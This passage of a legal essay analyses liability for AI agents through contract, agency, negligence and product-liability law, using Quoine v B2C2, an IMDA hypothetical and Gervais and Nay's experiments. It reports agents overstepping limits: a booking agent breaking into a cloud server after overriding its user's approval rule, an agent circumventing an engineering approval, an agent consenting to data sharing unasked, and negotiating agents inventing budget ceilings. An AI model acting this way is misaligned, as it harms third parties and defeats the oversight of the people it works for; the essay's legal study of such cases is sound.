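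Hoffman also argues that legislators have already settled the matter. He counts 49 states that have adopted UETA, and reads section 14 as treating whatever the agent did as the deployer's act. His reading goes somewhat beyond the text, which says that electronic agents "may" form a contract. UETA's drafters did write in their introduction that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", but they left other law to determine whether a record is attributable to a particular person.

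The corresponding federal statute, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, is more explicit about this condition. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when that is so, according to TinyFish, a company that builds software agents for the web. TinyFish also describes a memorandum, received by UETA's drafters before they finished, that proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's own acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The last defence would have given broad protection to companies that deploy language models, whose operation is often unpredictable.

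### A price 250 times the market rate

Under section 14, a court can find a contract without asking what anyone knew at the time. But some of the rules for getting out of a contract depend on knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with this problem after two automated systems traded at an absurd price:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders in the market between Bitcoin and another currency, Ethereum.
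2. Quoine's program had been responsible for about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange, which keep buyers and sellers supplied with offers. Without it, the list of open orders shrank over the next six days.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay Ethereum they had borrowed. It automatically placed orders to buy Ethereum for them at the best price available.
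4. The trading program of another company, B2C2, had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It fell back on one that a director, Maxime Boonen, had entered earlier, which was 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ethereum. The market rate was about 0.04.
5. The systems completed 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for about 3,093 Bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake.

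Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a basic term can undo a contract if the other side knew about the mistake. Courts can also set the contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. The judges had to decide what B2C2 knew, even though nobody there had known the trades were happening. Quoine proposed imagining that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades. Four of the five judges called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without anyone reviewing the trades first.

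The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind instead. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input would always produce the same output, so the reasons for its behaviour had to come from the person who wrote it. The trial judge had made a similar point about a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. With trading software, the relevant person is whoever made it work as it did, and that person may have finished the work long before the trade.

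The question was then whether Boonen, when he entered the price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. The trial judge found that he wasn't. Boonen wanted the program to keep running when the exchange had too few orders, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He first chose a very high price, then cut it to 50 Bitcoin and later to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

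The majority also rejected Quoine's defence for a separate reason. The buyers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, and the programs produced the prices they were designed to produce. That might have defeated the common-law claim of mistake without any inquiry into what Boonen knew. His knowledge mattered because the judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that the mistake was of a kind that could support the claim.

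Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had recognised as an error as soon as a person looked at it. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have given the same relief if the fault had been physical, such as a mouse eating the cable to Quoine's trading program.

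The majority replied that the email showed what Boonen thought after the trades, not before. They also stressed that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades but hadn't. This argument is strong for professional traders, who need to know which trades will stand. It is weaker for ordinary customers, who seldom get to bargain over how a company's software will treat them.

### When nobody wrote the rule

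Suppose the lamp customer means to offer to settle her complaint for $40 but types $4. The refund agent accepts, pays her $4 and closes the case. If a clerk had done this, a court could ask whether he noticed the slip. If a fixed workflow had accepted every offer below the amount claimed, a court could ask what the employee who wrote that rule had in mind. But the shop only told the refund agent to resolve the complaint, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the shop. Both could truthfully say that they never thought about typing errors. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the customer might be held to the $4 settlement.

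The column in The Business Times is right that B2C2's program did exactly what it was told every time and that AI agents mostly don't, but the problem depends more on who chose the rule than on whether the output is repeatable. Boonen picked the number 10 and could explain in court why he did. Nobody chose the rule that led the refund agent to accept $4, and that would be true even if engineers could make the agent give the same answer to the same complaint every time.

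Some of the majority's test would still apply. The judges considered what was known up to the moment of the contract, including what the person running the program knew. If the shop's manager learned from the log that customers often mistype their offers, and left the agent running to profit from it, the shop would have the relevant knowledge. She couldn't safely avoid this by refusing to read the log, because Singapore courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. And if the shop had instructed the agent to accept any low offer, including obvious mistakes, the instruction would be good evidence of what the shop intended.

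A case would be harder to decide if the agent's own records showed that it had generated the sentence "she probably means $40" before accepting $4. Courts often treat an employer as knowing what a clerk knows, and a court could decide to treat a business as knowing what its software recorded. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether it should, since B2C2's program kept no such records. Mance's test avoids the issue because it depends on what a reasonable person would have seen in the exchange, so it would probably help the customer even if the agent had no record of noticing her mistake. But it would also leave businesses less certain about which automated deals were final. Mance accepted that a court might have to refuse relief if an innocent third party had already bought what the first buyer received.

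### Steps the user never authorised

The shop had at least set its agent up to do things like the stock order and the $4 settlement. An agent went further in a controlled study that TinyFish describes, which was accepted to the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The experimenters asked the agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. While doing so, it also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising. It had concluded that this step was necessary, and it didn't ask anyone.

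The law of agency has long dealt with people who do more than their principals asked. Under American law, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. The refund agent has actual authority, in a loose sense, to pay the customer her $40. Suppose the shop has secretly forbidden the agent to offer compensation, but the agent promises her a $60 voucher in the shop's chat window. She can't see this instruction, and the shop has presented the chat as the place to settle complaints. If courts applied the rules for human agents, the shop would probably have to honour the promise. A spending limit in the payment software would block the payment, but it wouldn't cancel the promise.

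If the agent instead hired a law firm by email to sue the carrier, it would probably have neither kind of authority. The shop wouldn't ordinarily be bound unless it later ratified the deal, for example by knowingly accepting the firm's work. The company in Hoffman's scenario risks ratifying its deal in this way, because its staff keep accepting goods on Monday. The law firm could often recover its loss from a human clerk who exceeded his authority, but it can't recover anything from software.

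Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Toomey would deny that a language model believes anything. A court could ask instead what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instruction. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on the outsider's beliefs. UETA's drafters avoided both tests by calling the software a tool. But because a tool has no authority to exceed, a deployer could be answerable for more than the employer of a clerk who acted outside his authority. The memorandum's proposed defence for lack of authority would have narrowed that difference.

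In the CHI study, actual authority would depend partly on whether the website really required data sharing. Permission to do a task usually covers the necessary steps, so if sharing was required, the user arguably authorised the agent to agree to it, although she might have preferred to give up the subscription. If sharing was optional, the agent misread the page, and her instruction didn't cover its mistake. The website's owner would have difficulty showing apparent authority if it didn't know that software was clicking the buttons. It would have believed that the user herself had consented, and would have to argue that she is responsible for whatever her tool does.

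Even if that argument worked for the subscription, it might not work for the data. European data-protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, and this user didn't know that anyone had asked her. It hardly matters here whether the agent intended to share the data. To prevent the problem, a developer could make the agent stop at every request for consent and show it to the user, which would also provide evidence of what she had authorised.

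In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American employment case, the alleged "agent" is the company that supplied the software, not the software itself. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. She didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred. As a company, Workday can appear in court, hand over its records and pay damages.

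## A booking agent that breaks into a server: negligence when no one chose the step

The employers that used Workday's software could settle by contract who would pay if it went wrong. But an AI agent can also harm strangers who have no contract with anyone involved. They usually have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) considers an invented case of this kind. The working group behind it had more than 20 members from Singapore's legal community, including academics, practising lawyers and employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

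### A class that opens at midnight

Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer for its user, clicking and typing as a person would. In its terms, Y forbids illegal uses, warns that the agent may take unexpected actions, and makes users responsible for whatever it does. One user, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document, stored with a cloud provider, Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. Whenever she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as a purchase.

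One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the agent can't open her document. It breaks into Z's servers, even though Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other documents on the servers public. Thieves use some of the leaked data to impersonate its owners, who also lose money.

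According to the reasoning the model generated before the break-in, the step was high-impact and the agent would normally have raised it with Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full. Alice had given the agent permission to read the document, but nobody had authorized it to break into the server to do so.

To win a negligence claim, Z and the people whose data leaked would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them loss that wasn't too remote.

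### Who owed a duty to strangers

In Singapore, one party owes another a duty of care only if the harm is foreseeable, the relationship between them is close enough, which lawyers call proximity, and there is no policy reason against a duty. The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z. Proximity was more difficult, because Y had no dealings with Z and the developer of the model, as The Business Times points out, has probably never heard of Z. If Y owed Z a duty, it might also owe one to every other company with a server.

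One answer is that companies sell these agents for very large-scale use, and people already expect companies to fix security flaws in products they have sold. Some members also argued that a party with more control over an agent is closer to its potential victims. This argument is stronger against Y, which gave the agent broad access to the web, than against the model developer. Alice is presumably Z's customer, which makes her closer to Z in one sense, but she controlled very little.

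The agent's apparent knowledge makes no difference here, because a duty depends on the relationships between people and on what they could have foreseen, and the agent's midnight record does not change either.

### What reasonable care required

The group then asked what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
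|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and the model's built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and telling Y how often it fails |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the tool carries out clicks and keystrokes | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools, permissions and approval steps | Testing for unsafe behaviour, adding safeguards and disclosing the remaining risks |
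| Alice | Her instructions, and any supervision | Telling the agent to ask first, which she did |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Industry-standard measures, and perhaps measures aimed at AI agents |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user. It's hard to see what more such a person should have done. She could have stayed up to watch the assistant, but then it would have been little use for midnight bookings. Z is mainly a claimant, although careless security could have reduced its compensation and exposed it to claims from the people whose data leaked.

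That leaves Y and the model developer. The reasoning record suggests that Alice's safeguard was only a sentence in the text the model received, and that the model overrode it because of the chance of missing a class. Y could have put the approval step in separate software, as the shop did with its refund limits, so that the agent had to wait if Alice didn't answer. Separate software might not recognise every dangerous command, but here the model had itself labelled the step as high-impact, and Y could have designed the system to stop whenever such a label appeared.

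The group heard about a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval. Y might argue that nobody could think of everything, but a company that knew of such cases should probably test what its own agent does when nobody answers. How much testing is enough remains unclear, and members disagreed about how much of the burden belongs to the model developer, which controls the model's basic behaviour but can't foresee every use.

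### Whose knowledge the record could be

IMDA notes that when an agent follows instructions, a court can "look through" it to the intentions of the person who gave them. Alice told the agent to ask first, so a court that did this would find that she wanted the opposite of what happened. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the court would look to the programmers at Y and the model developer, who probably never imagined this break-in. The group considered it an open question whether that approach applies to such agents.

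A court might instead treat the record as Y's knowledge, as it often would with a clerk's thoughts. It would then be treating Y as a company that knowingly broke into a server, although nobody at Y chose to. Negligence doesn't require this fiction, because it depends on what a reasonable company would have anticipated and done. Y's awareness of the risk would matter more if the claimants alleged recklessness.

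As with the shop manager and her log, the claimants could also rely on anything Y's staff had learned from earlier records, such as that the agent tended to skip approvals when users were asleep.

### What caused the loss

The claimants must also show that the breach made a difference. Suppose Y argues that Alice worded her instruction badly. The record suggests that better wording wouldn't have helped, since the agent had the rule and didn't follow it. But IMDA warns that such records may not accurately describe how a model reached its output. An expert could get better evidence by running copies of the agent in a sealed environment, some with Alice's wording and some with stricter wording. If both groups broke in about equally often, her wording probably made no difference.

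Few identity-theft victims could pay for that experiment or get access to the model. Some members thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify the fault, partly because nobody can say how much training data would have been enough. Others replied that courts already handle difficult evidence and divide blame among several defendants.

At this stage, the agent's apparent knowledge could weaken the claim most. When a burglar enters through a door that someone carelessly left unlocked, a court may hold that the burglar's deliberate crime caused the loss, not the carelessness. Y could argue that its agent was like the burglar, because it recognised how serious the step was and went ahead. But the victims can sue a burglar, at least in principle, and they can't sue the agent. If courts accepted Y's argument, a company would be safer from liability the more its agent's behaviour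 resembled deliberate wrongdoing. Even when the wrongdoer is human, courts often reject this argument if the defendant was supposed to guard against that very act, and keeping the agent within the law was arguably Y's job.

*Acting with AI* (2026) sorts such cases differently, using Bratman's theory of planning to distinguish pure tool use, collaborative planning between user and system, and autonomous drift. It proposes applying the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings to pure tool use, and treating collaborative planning much like hiring an independent contractor, where courts consider who had control. Alice didn't plan the break-in with the agent or use the agent as a tool to carry it out, so her case looks most like drift.

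### How much a company has to foresee

Defendants pay only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, but the way the harm came about need not have been foreseeable. In IMDA's example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough for the harm to count as foreseeable.

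The result therefore depends on how a court describes the type of harm. "An assistant with access to private documents exposes private data" sounds foreseeable, while "an assistant for booking classes attacks a cloud company" sounds far-fetched. The group thought the break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation from everyday errands. Some members answered that unexpected acts are foreseeable because everyone knows agents do unexpected things, but that goes too far because it would make every harm foreseeable. A claimant still has to name a type of harm that a sensible company would have worried about.

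The list of such harms is growing. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, and in July, agents from OpenAI broke into the platform Hugging Face. A company that released an assistant like Y's after that would find it harder to call a break-in unforeseeable. The reasoning record wouldn't affect this, since Y had to foresee the harm when it designed and released the agent, before the record existed.

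The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even though everyone in the case took reasonable care. If so, the negligence claims would fail, and Z and the victims of identity theft would bear their own losses.

### California's limit on blaming the software

In California, Y couldn't defend itself by comparing its agent to a burglar. AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

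Legislators added the reference to other defences and evidence after the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators, found no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, but cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an attempt.

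Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Y could no longer avoid liability by arguing that the agent was the wrongdoer, however deliberate its reasoning looked. But Y could still argue that it had tested the agent properly and that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, and Z would still have to prove negligence. A skilful lawyer could probably recast much of the prohibited argument as one about foreseeability. The prohibition also covers Alice, because she "used" the agent. She couldn't blame its autonomy either, but she could point to her instruction and to Y's design.

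### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), imposes liability without fault, which it justifies as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product and treats a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, as a manufacturer, so Y would count as one.

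The member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, with less than four months left, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that five countries had made no known public progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, a date the EU corrected from 9 December. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

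A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts will also consider whether a product can keep learning after release. They wouldn't need to know whether the agent understood what it was doing. Its reasoning record would still be useful evidence of a defect, because people can reasonably expect an assistant with an approval rule to follow that rule.

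The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers that aren't defendants, which might include the developer of Y's model. In most countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability if the science of the day couldn't have revealed the defect, although Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Y would struggle to use this defence now that similar failures are public.

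But if Alice's case happened in the EU, the directive would cover very few of the losses. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out Z. The people whose data leaked qualify, but according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), financial losses, such as savings lost to an identity thief, fall outside the directive. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, such as family photographs.

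She and Z could still sue under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such rules, but that EU lawmakers are divided on them. Italy already has a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them claim directly from liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

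### Dogs, wolves and owners

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can answer for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* traces the idea to medieval English law on animals, and gives examples much like these:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
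|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents |

Owners would pay for the harm done by Pomeranians and pit bulls. Regulators would oversee pit bulls more closely and keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. A bank's website could refuse an agent without one, though a tag wouldn't stop an agent that breaks in. He suggests insurance pools or compensation funds for harm by systems that nobody can trace to an owner, and perhaps giving those systems a legal status like a corporation's. That status would help victims only if the system had money or insurance.

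Y's agent is hard to classify as a Pomeranian or a wolf. Y sold it for restaurant bookings, which suggests a Pomeranian, but it held card details and could break into a server. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so classification would have to depend on what the agent can do, not on how its maker advertises it. It's also unclear whether the owner is Y, which built the agent, or Alice, who used it that night.

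Animal law suggests looking at what Y knew rather than what the agent knew. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a dog was strictly liable for a bite if he knew that the dog tended to bite, and the keeper of a wild animal was liable whatever he knew. Whether the animal meant any harm did not matter. By analogy, one earlier break-in that Y knew about might be enough to make Y liable for the next.

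### Paying for a step nobody could prevent

Strict liability might make a party pay for a step it couldn't have prevented. Some members of the working group feared that this would deter companies from offering agents, because the harm could spread far beyond the original task. They also worried about moral hazard. Users might become careless if someone else always paid, and companies that tested thoroughly would be liable on the same terms as companies that didn't. The Business Times column goes further, claiming that the incentive to test "disappears".

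That claim is too strong. Suppose each break-in costs Y $200,000, and $300,000 of testing a year would reduce the number from four to one. Y would save $600,000 in compensation, twice what it spent on testing. Strict liability removes the legal reward for proving that one was careful, but careful companies still have fewer accidents to pay for. The worry about users is more convincing, because Alice would have less reason to limit the agent's access if she never had to pay for anything it did.

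Supporters of strict liability can argue that Y should pay even for break-ins that testing would not prevent, because it chose the assistant's permissions. Y could have sold an assistant limited to approved booking sites, but it sold one that could use any site and charged for the convenience. Y can also insure against break-ins. If it has 500,000 customers and expects one break-in a year costing $2 million, the cost is $4 per customer a year, whereas one person who never used the product might lose $10,000 to an identity thief.

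Insurance has limits, however, because many assistants may run on the same model, so a single flaw could cause break-ins at hundreds of companies on the same night. Insurers prefer independent accidents, and might charge high premiums or cap coverage at a low amount. The group considered limiting strict liability by capping the amount, restricting it to high-risk uses or consumer products, or covering only victims within a set number of steps. A limit of one step might cover Z but not the people whose data was on its servers, who are least able to absorb the loss.

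The reply about permissions and insurance doesn't apply equally to every party. The maker of the browser tool didn't choose what Y's agent could do with it. Alice chose some permissions, but she limited them sensibly, and she can't easily buy insurance against a cyberattack by her own assistant. The European think tank interface points to the United Kingdom's law on automated vehicles, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. Under a similar rule for agents, Y would naturally pay first. The working group discussed having one party compensate the victims and then recover a share from others in the chain. Y and the model developer could argue about the agent's training and reasoning record after the victims had been paid.

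## A proposal to treat intent as a legal function, and its experiments

A person suing Company Y for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. But fraud and most serious crimes require intent or something close to it, and in other areas of law intent can increase what a defendant has to pay. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can apply such rules to AI agents without deciding whether the agents have minds. In their view, courts have always inferred intent from conduct, imputed it from one party to another, or constructed it when there was a legal reason to attach a consequence, rather than simply reporting what went on in someone's head.

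### What intent does in law

Gervais and Nay describe three legal functions of intent. In contract law, it separates binding promises from talk, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, where the farmer's outward words bound him even though he was privately joking. In criminal law, intent determines how much blame a person deserves. In tort, it marks conduct as especially dangerous, which can justify wider liability and punitive damages.

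Companies are the proposal's best example of intent without a single mind behind it. For more than a century, American courts have convicted corporations by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's, and some courts also add together what several employees knew. Suppose one employee at the lamp shop knows a certain lamp overheats, and another knows the shop still sells it. Neither knows enough to be guilty of anything, but a court might treat the shop as knowing both facts.

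These examples show that legal intent can differ from anyone's actual intent. But Zehmer had a mind, and Toomey reads the same case as a rule about finding out what he was thinking. The shop's knowledge likewise consists of things that people knew. Neither example involves conduct that nobody had in mind. Gervais and Nay reply that someone chose to deploy the AI agent, and the electronic-agent statutes also find the intention for a contract in that choice. But the choice is much less specific than the agent's act, as with the 500 lamps.

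### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay divide the problem into three layers. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, with rights and duties. Attribution concerns who the law treats as having acted, and with what intent. Governance covers ways to control risk and pay for harm, such as regulation and insurance. If the refund agent promises a customer a $60 voucher, a court can hold that the shop owes her the voucher without considering whether the agent is a legal person. Legislators can separately decide whether shops should carry insurance for such promises.

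One objection is that a system with legally recognised intentions is effectively a legal person. Gervais and Nay answer that intent is attributed for one legal rule at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional in tort needn't count as intentional in a criminal trial. Attributing intent also gives the system no right to sue or own property, and it leaves responsibility with a human principal.

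That last point assumes that a court can find a principal. Gervais and Nay themselves note that, in several American states, an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced, but an AI agent sometimes has no such person behind it. If somebody set up a company with $500, left an agent in charge and disappeared, the agent's acts could be attributed to the company, but it would have only $500 to compensate the victims.

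### Fifty attempts to build a server

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the behaviour from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to create a working server that would check who was asking before answering requests from other programs. The test environment included up to four obstacles: missing software, files the agent had no permission to change, a conflict over a network port, and a configuration that became corrupted while the agent worked. The order and severity of the obstacles varied at random across 50 trials.

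The agent never changed its goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and it sometimes switched programming languages or wrote its own replacement for a missing component. Completion was highest in the "extreme" trials, which combined all four obstacles. Gervais and Nay think that severe failures forced the agent to abandon a broken approach, while milder ones made it more likely to keep patching.

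The paper doesn't give the completion rates, the number of trials at each level of severity, or the name of the model. If the 50 trials were split evenly among four levels, each level had 12 or 13, and two extra successes would raise a level's completion rate by about 16 percentage points. The surprising result about severity could therefore be due to chance. The finding on goals is firmer, but even with no switches in 50 independent trials, the true rate of switching could be almost 6%.

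A larger problem is the lack of a baseline. An installation script with a list of fallbacks would never switch goals either. Gervais and Nay could have compared the agent with such a script, or with human programmers facing the same obstacles.

Courts infer purpose from persistence because people without the purpose usually stop. A man who tries three doors and a window of a locked house probably wants to get in, since someone at the wrong address would have left after the first door. The agent had only one instruction. If it would persist at any task it was given, its persistence is evidence of little more than that it was following an instruction.

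People can intend to do what they are told. An experimenter could test what the agent was aiming at by guaranteeing the outcome, as Ward and colleagues proposed. Halfway through, she could tell the agent that a colleague had already built a working server. If the agent stopped, its earlier steps had depended on the need for a server. If it built a second one, it was probably following the wording of its instruction. Even a clear result would concern only functional intent, which is all that Gervais and Nay need.

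### A hundred negotiations

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's instructions were to keep costs down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically after fewer than half the allowed exchanges.

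The agents wrote contract terms that nobody had suggested to them. They also bluffed by opening with extreme offers, inventing budget ceilings, and claiming cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentation is a predictable result of letting such agents bargain, rather than a rare malfunction.

Reaching agreement every time doesn't necessarily show skill, because a good negotiator sometimes refuses a deal. Park and colleagues suspected that training had made the characters in Smallville too cooperative, and these agents may have had the same fault. Gervais and Nay list the efficiency of the final deals among their measures but report no figures for it. They also don't say whether refusing a deal would have been sensible under any of the starting conditions.

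Suppose a buyer's agent bluffs that it can't pay more than $50,000, although nobody gave it a limit. It may have said this because claiming a limit would lower the price, or because buyers in its training text tend to mention one. Fixing the price in advance would help to separate these explanations, since claiming a limit could then no longer lower it.

A seller who gave a discount because of the false ceiling might sue. Principals are generally answerable for false statements their agents make within the scope of their authority, but fraud usually requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care. The buyer's manager may not know her agent made the statement. A court that accepted functional intent could treat the lie as deliberate and hold her company liable for fraud. The seller might not need to prove fraud, because many legal systems let a party cancel a contract after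 even an innocent false statement. Functional intent would then mainly affect how severe the remedy was.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how far a system can go beyond its instructions, but it also makes the results less reliable. Scoring the trials required judgment about what counted as a new goal or a new strategy, and some of the categories were awkward. For example, several trials scored as "gave up" had produced complete code that the obstacles prevented from running. The paper describes no independent check of the scores and includes no logs that would let other researchers check them.

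### Evidence of intent or reasons for liability

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Applied to Alice's booking agent, they might look like this:

| Factor | In Alice's case | What it helps a court decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The agent chose to break in | How far the act went beyond anyone's instructions |
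| Goal persistence | It found a way around the outage | Whether the act served a goal |
| Induced reliance | Y sold it as an assistant that could work alone | What Y led its users to expect |
| Opacity | Its reasoning record may be inaccurate | How much proof to demand from the victims |
| Deployment context | It had card details and broad access to the web | How much care the situation called for |

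Only autonomy and persistence describe behaviour that might be evidence of the agent's intent. Opacity is a reason to help victims prove their case, but it isn't evidence of intent, just as an unexplained lift failure doesn't show that the lift meant to fall. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant that controls a system but can't explain it, which is sensible whether or not the system intended anything. Induced reliance can reveal the company's intention rather than the agent's, for example when a company makes a chatbot seem caring so that people keep talking to it.

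Gervais and Nay's main recent example is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerns a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, the chatbot didn't direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and he took his own life soon afterwards. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case because the company's design choices might have created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. The decision supports their claim that courts can deal with these systems without finding that they have minds. It gives less support to calling the chatbot's conduct intentional, since the court didn't need to find intent either.

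Gervais and Nay accept that their factors don't prove intent in any deeper sense, but say the factors "justify attribution for particular doctrinal purposes". Attributing intent can also affect insurance, because many liability policies exclude harm that the insured party intended. If a court called the break-in intentional partly because nobody could explain it, Y's insurer might refuse to pay, and the people whose data leaked could receive less. Unlike the Functional Intentionality Test, which has explicit thresholds, the factors have no weights or threshold, so two judges could agree about everything in the table and still reach opposite conclusions.

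### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would put less weight on intent. They compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but can hurt people. They would judge the people who build and use the programs by objective standards. Depending on the area of law, the standard might be reasonable care, strict liability, or the very high level of care that a financial adviser may owe a client. A shop that replaced a clerk with software would owe its customers at least as much care as before.

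Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs "where necessary", by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Their proposal is closer to Gervais and Nay's than it seems from Gervais and Nay's paper, which cites their article as an example of the view that machines can't have intentions because they lack minds. The two pairs differ mostly in how often they think courts need to ascribe intentions.

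Ayres and Balkin argue for objective standards by looking at why the law has subjective ones. An American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Without that protection, people might not feel free to criticise politicians. A language model has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. If it falsely accuses someone of a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its developers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings, not whether the model acted with malice. But if a user designs a prompt to produce defamatory claims about a politician and publishes the result, the user acts with malice.

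Although a model can't fear lawsuits, the company that develops it can. That company might make its model refuse to discuss politicians' records at all, and readers would lose accurate information along with the invented claims. Ayres and Balkin reply that the interests of listeners don't justify a subjective standard for a program with no subjective intentions. The danger is also smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for every false sentence.

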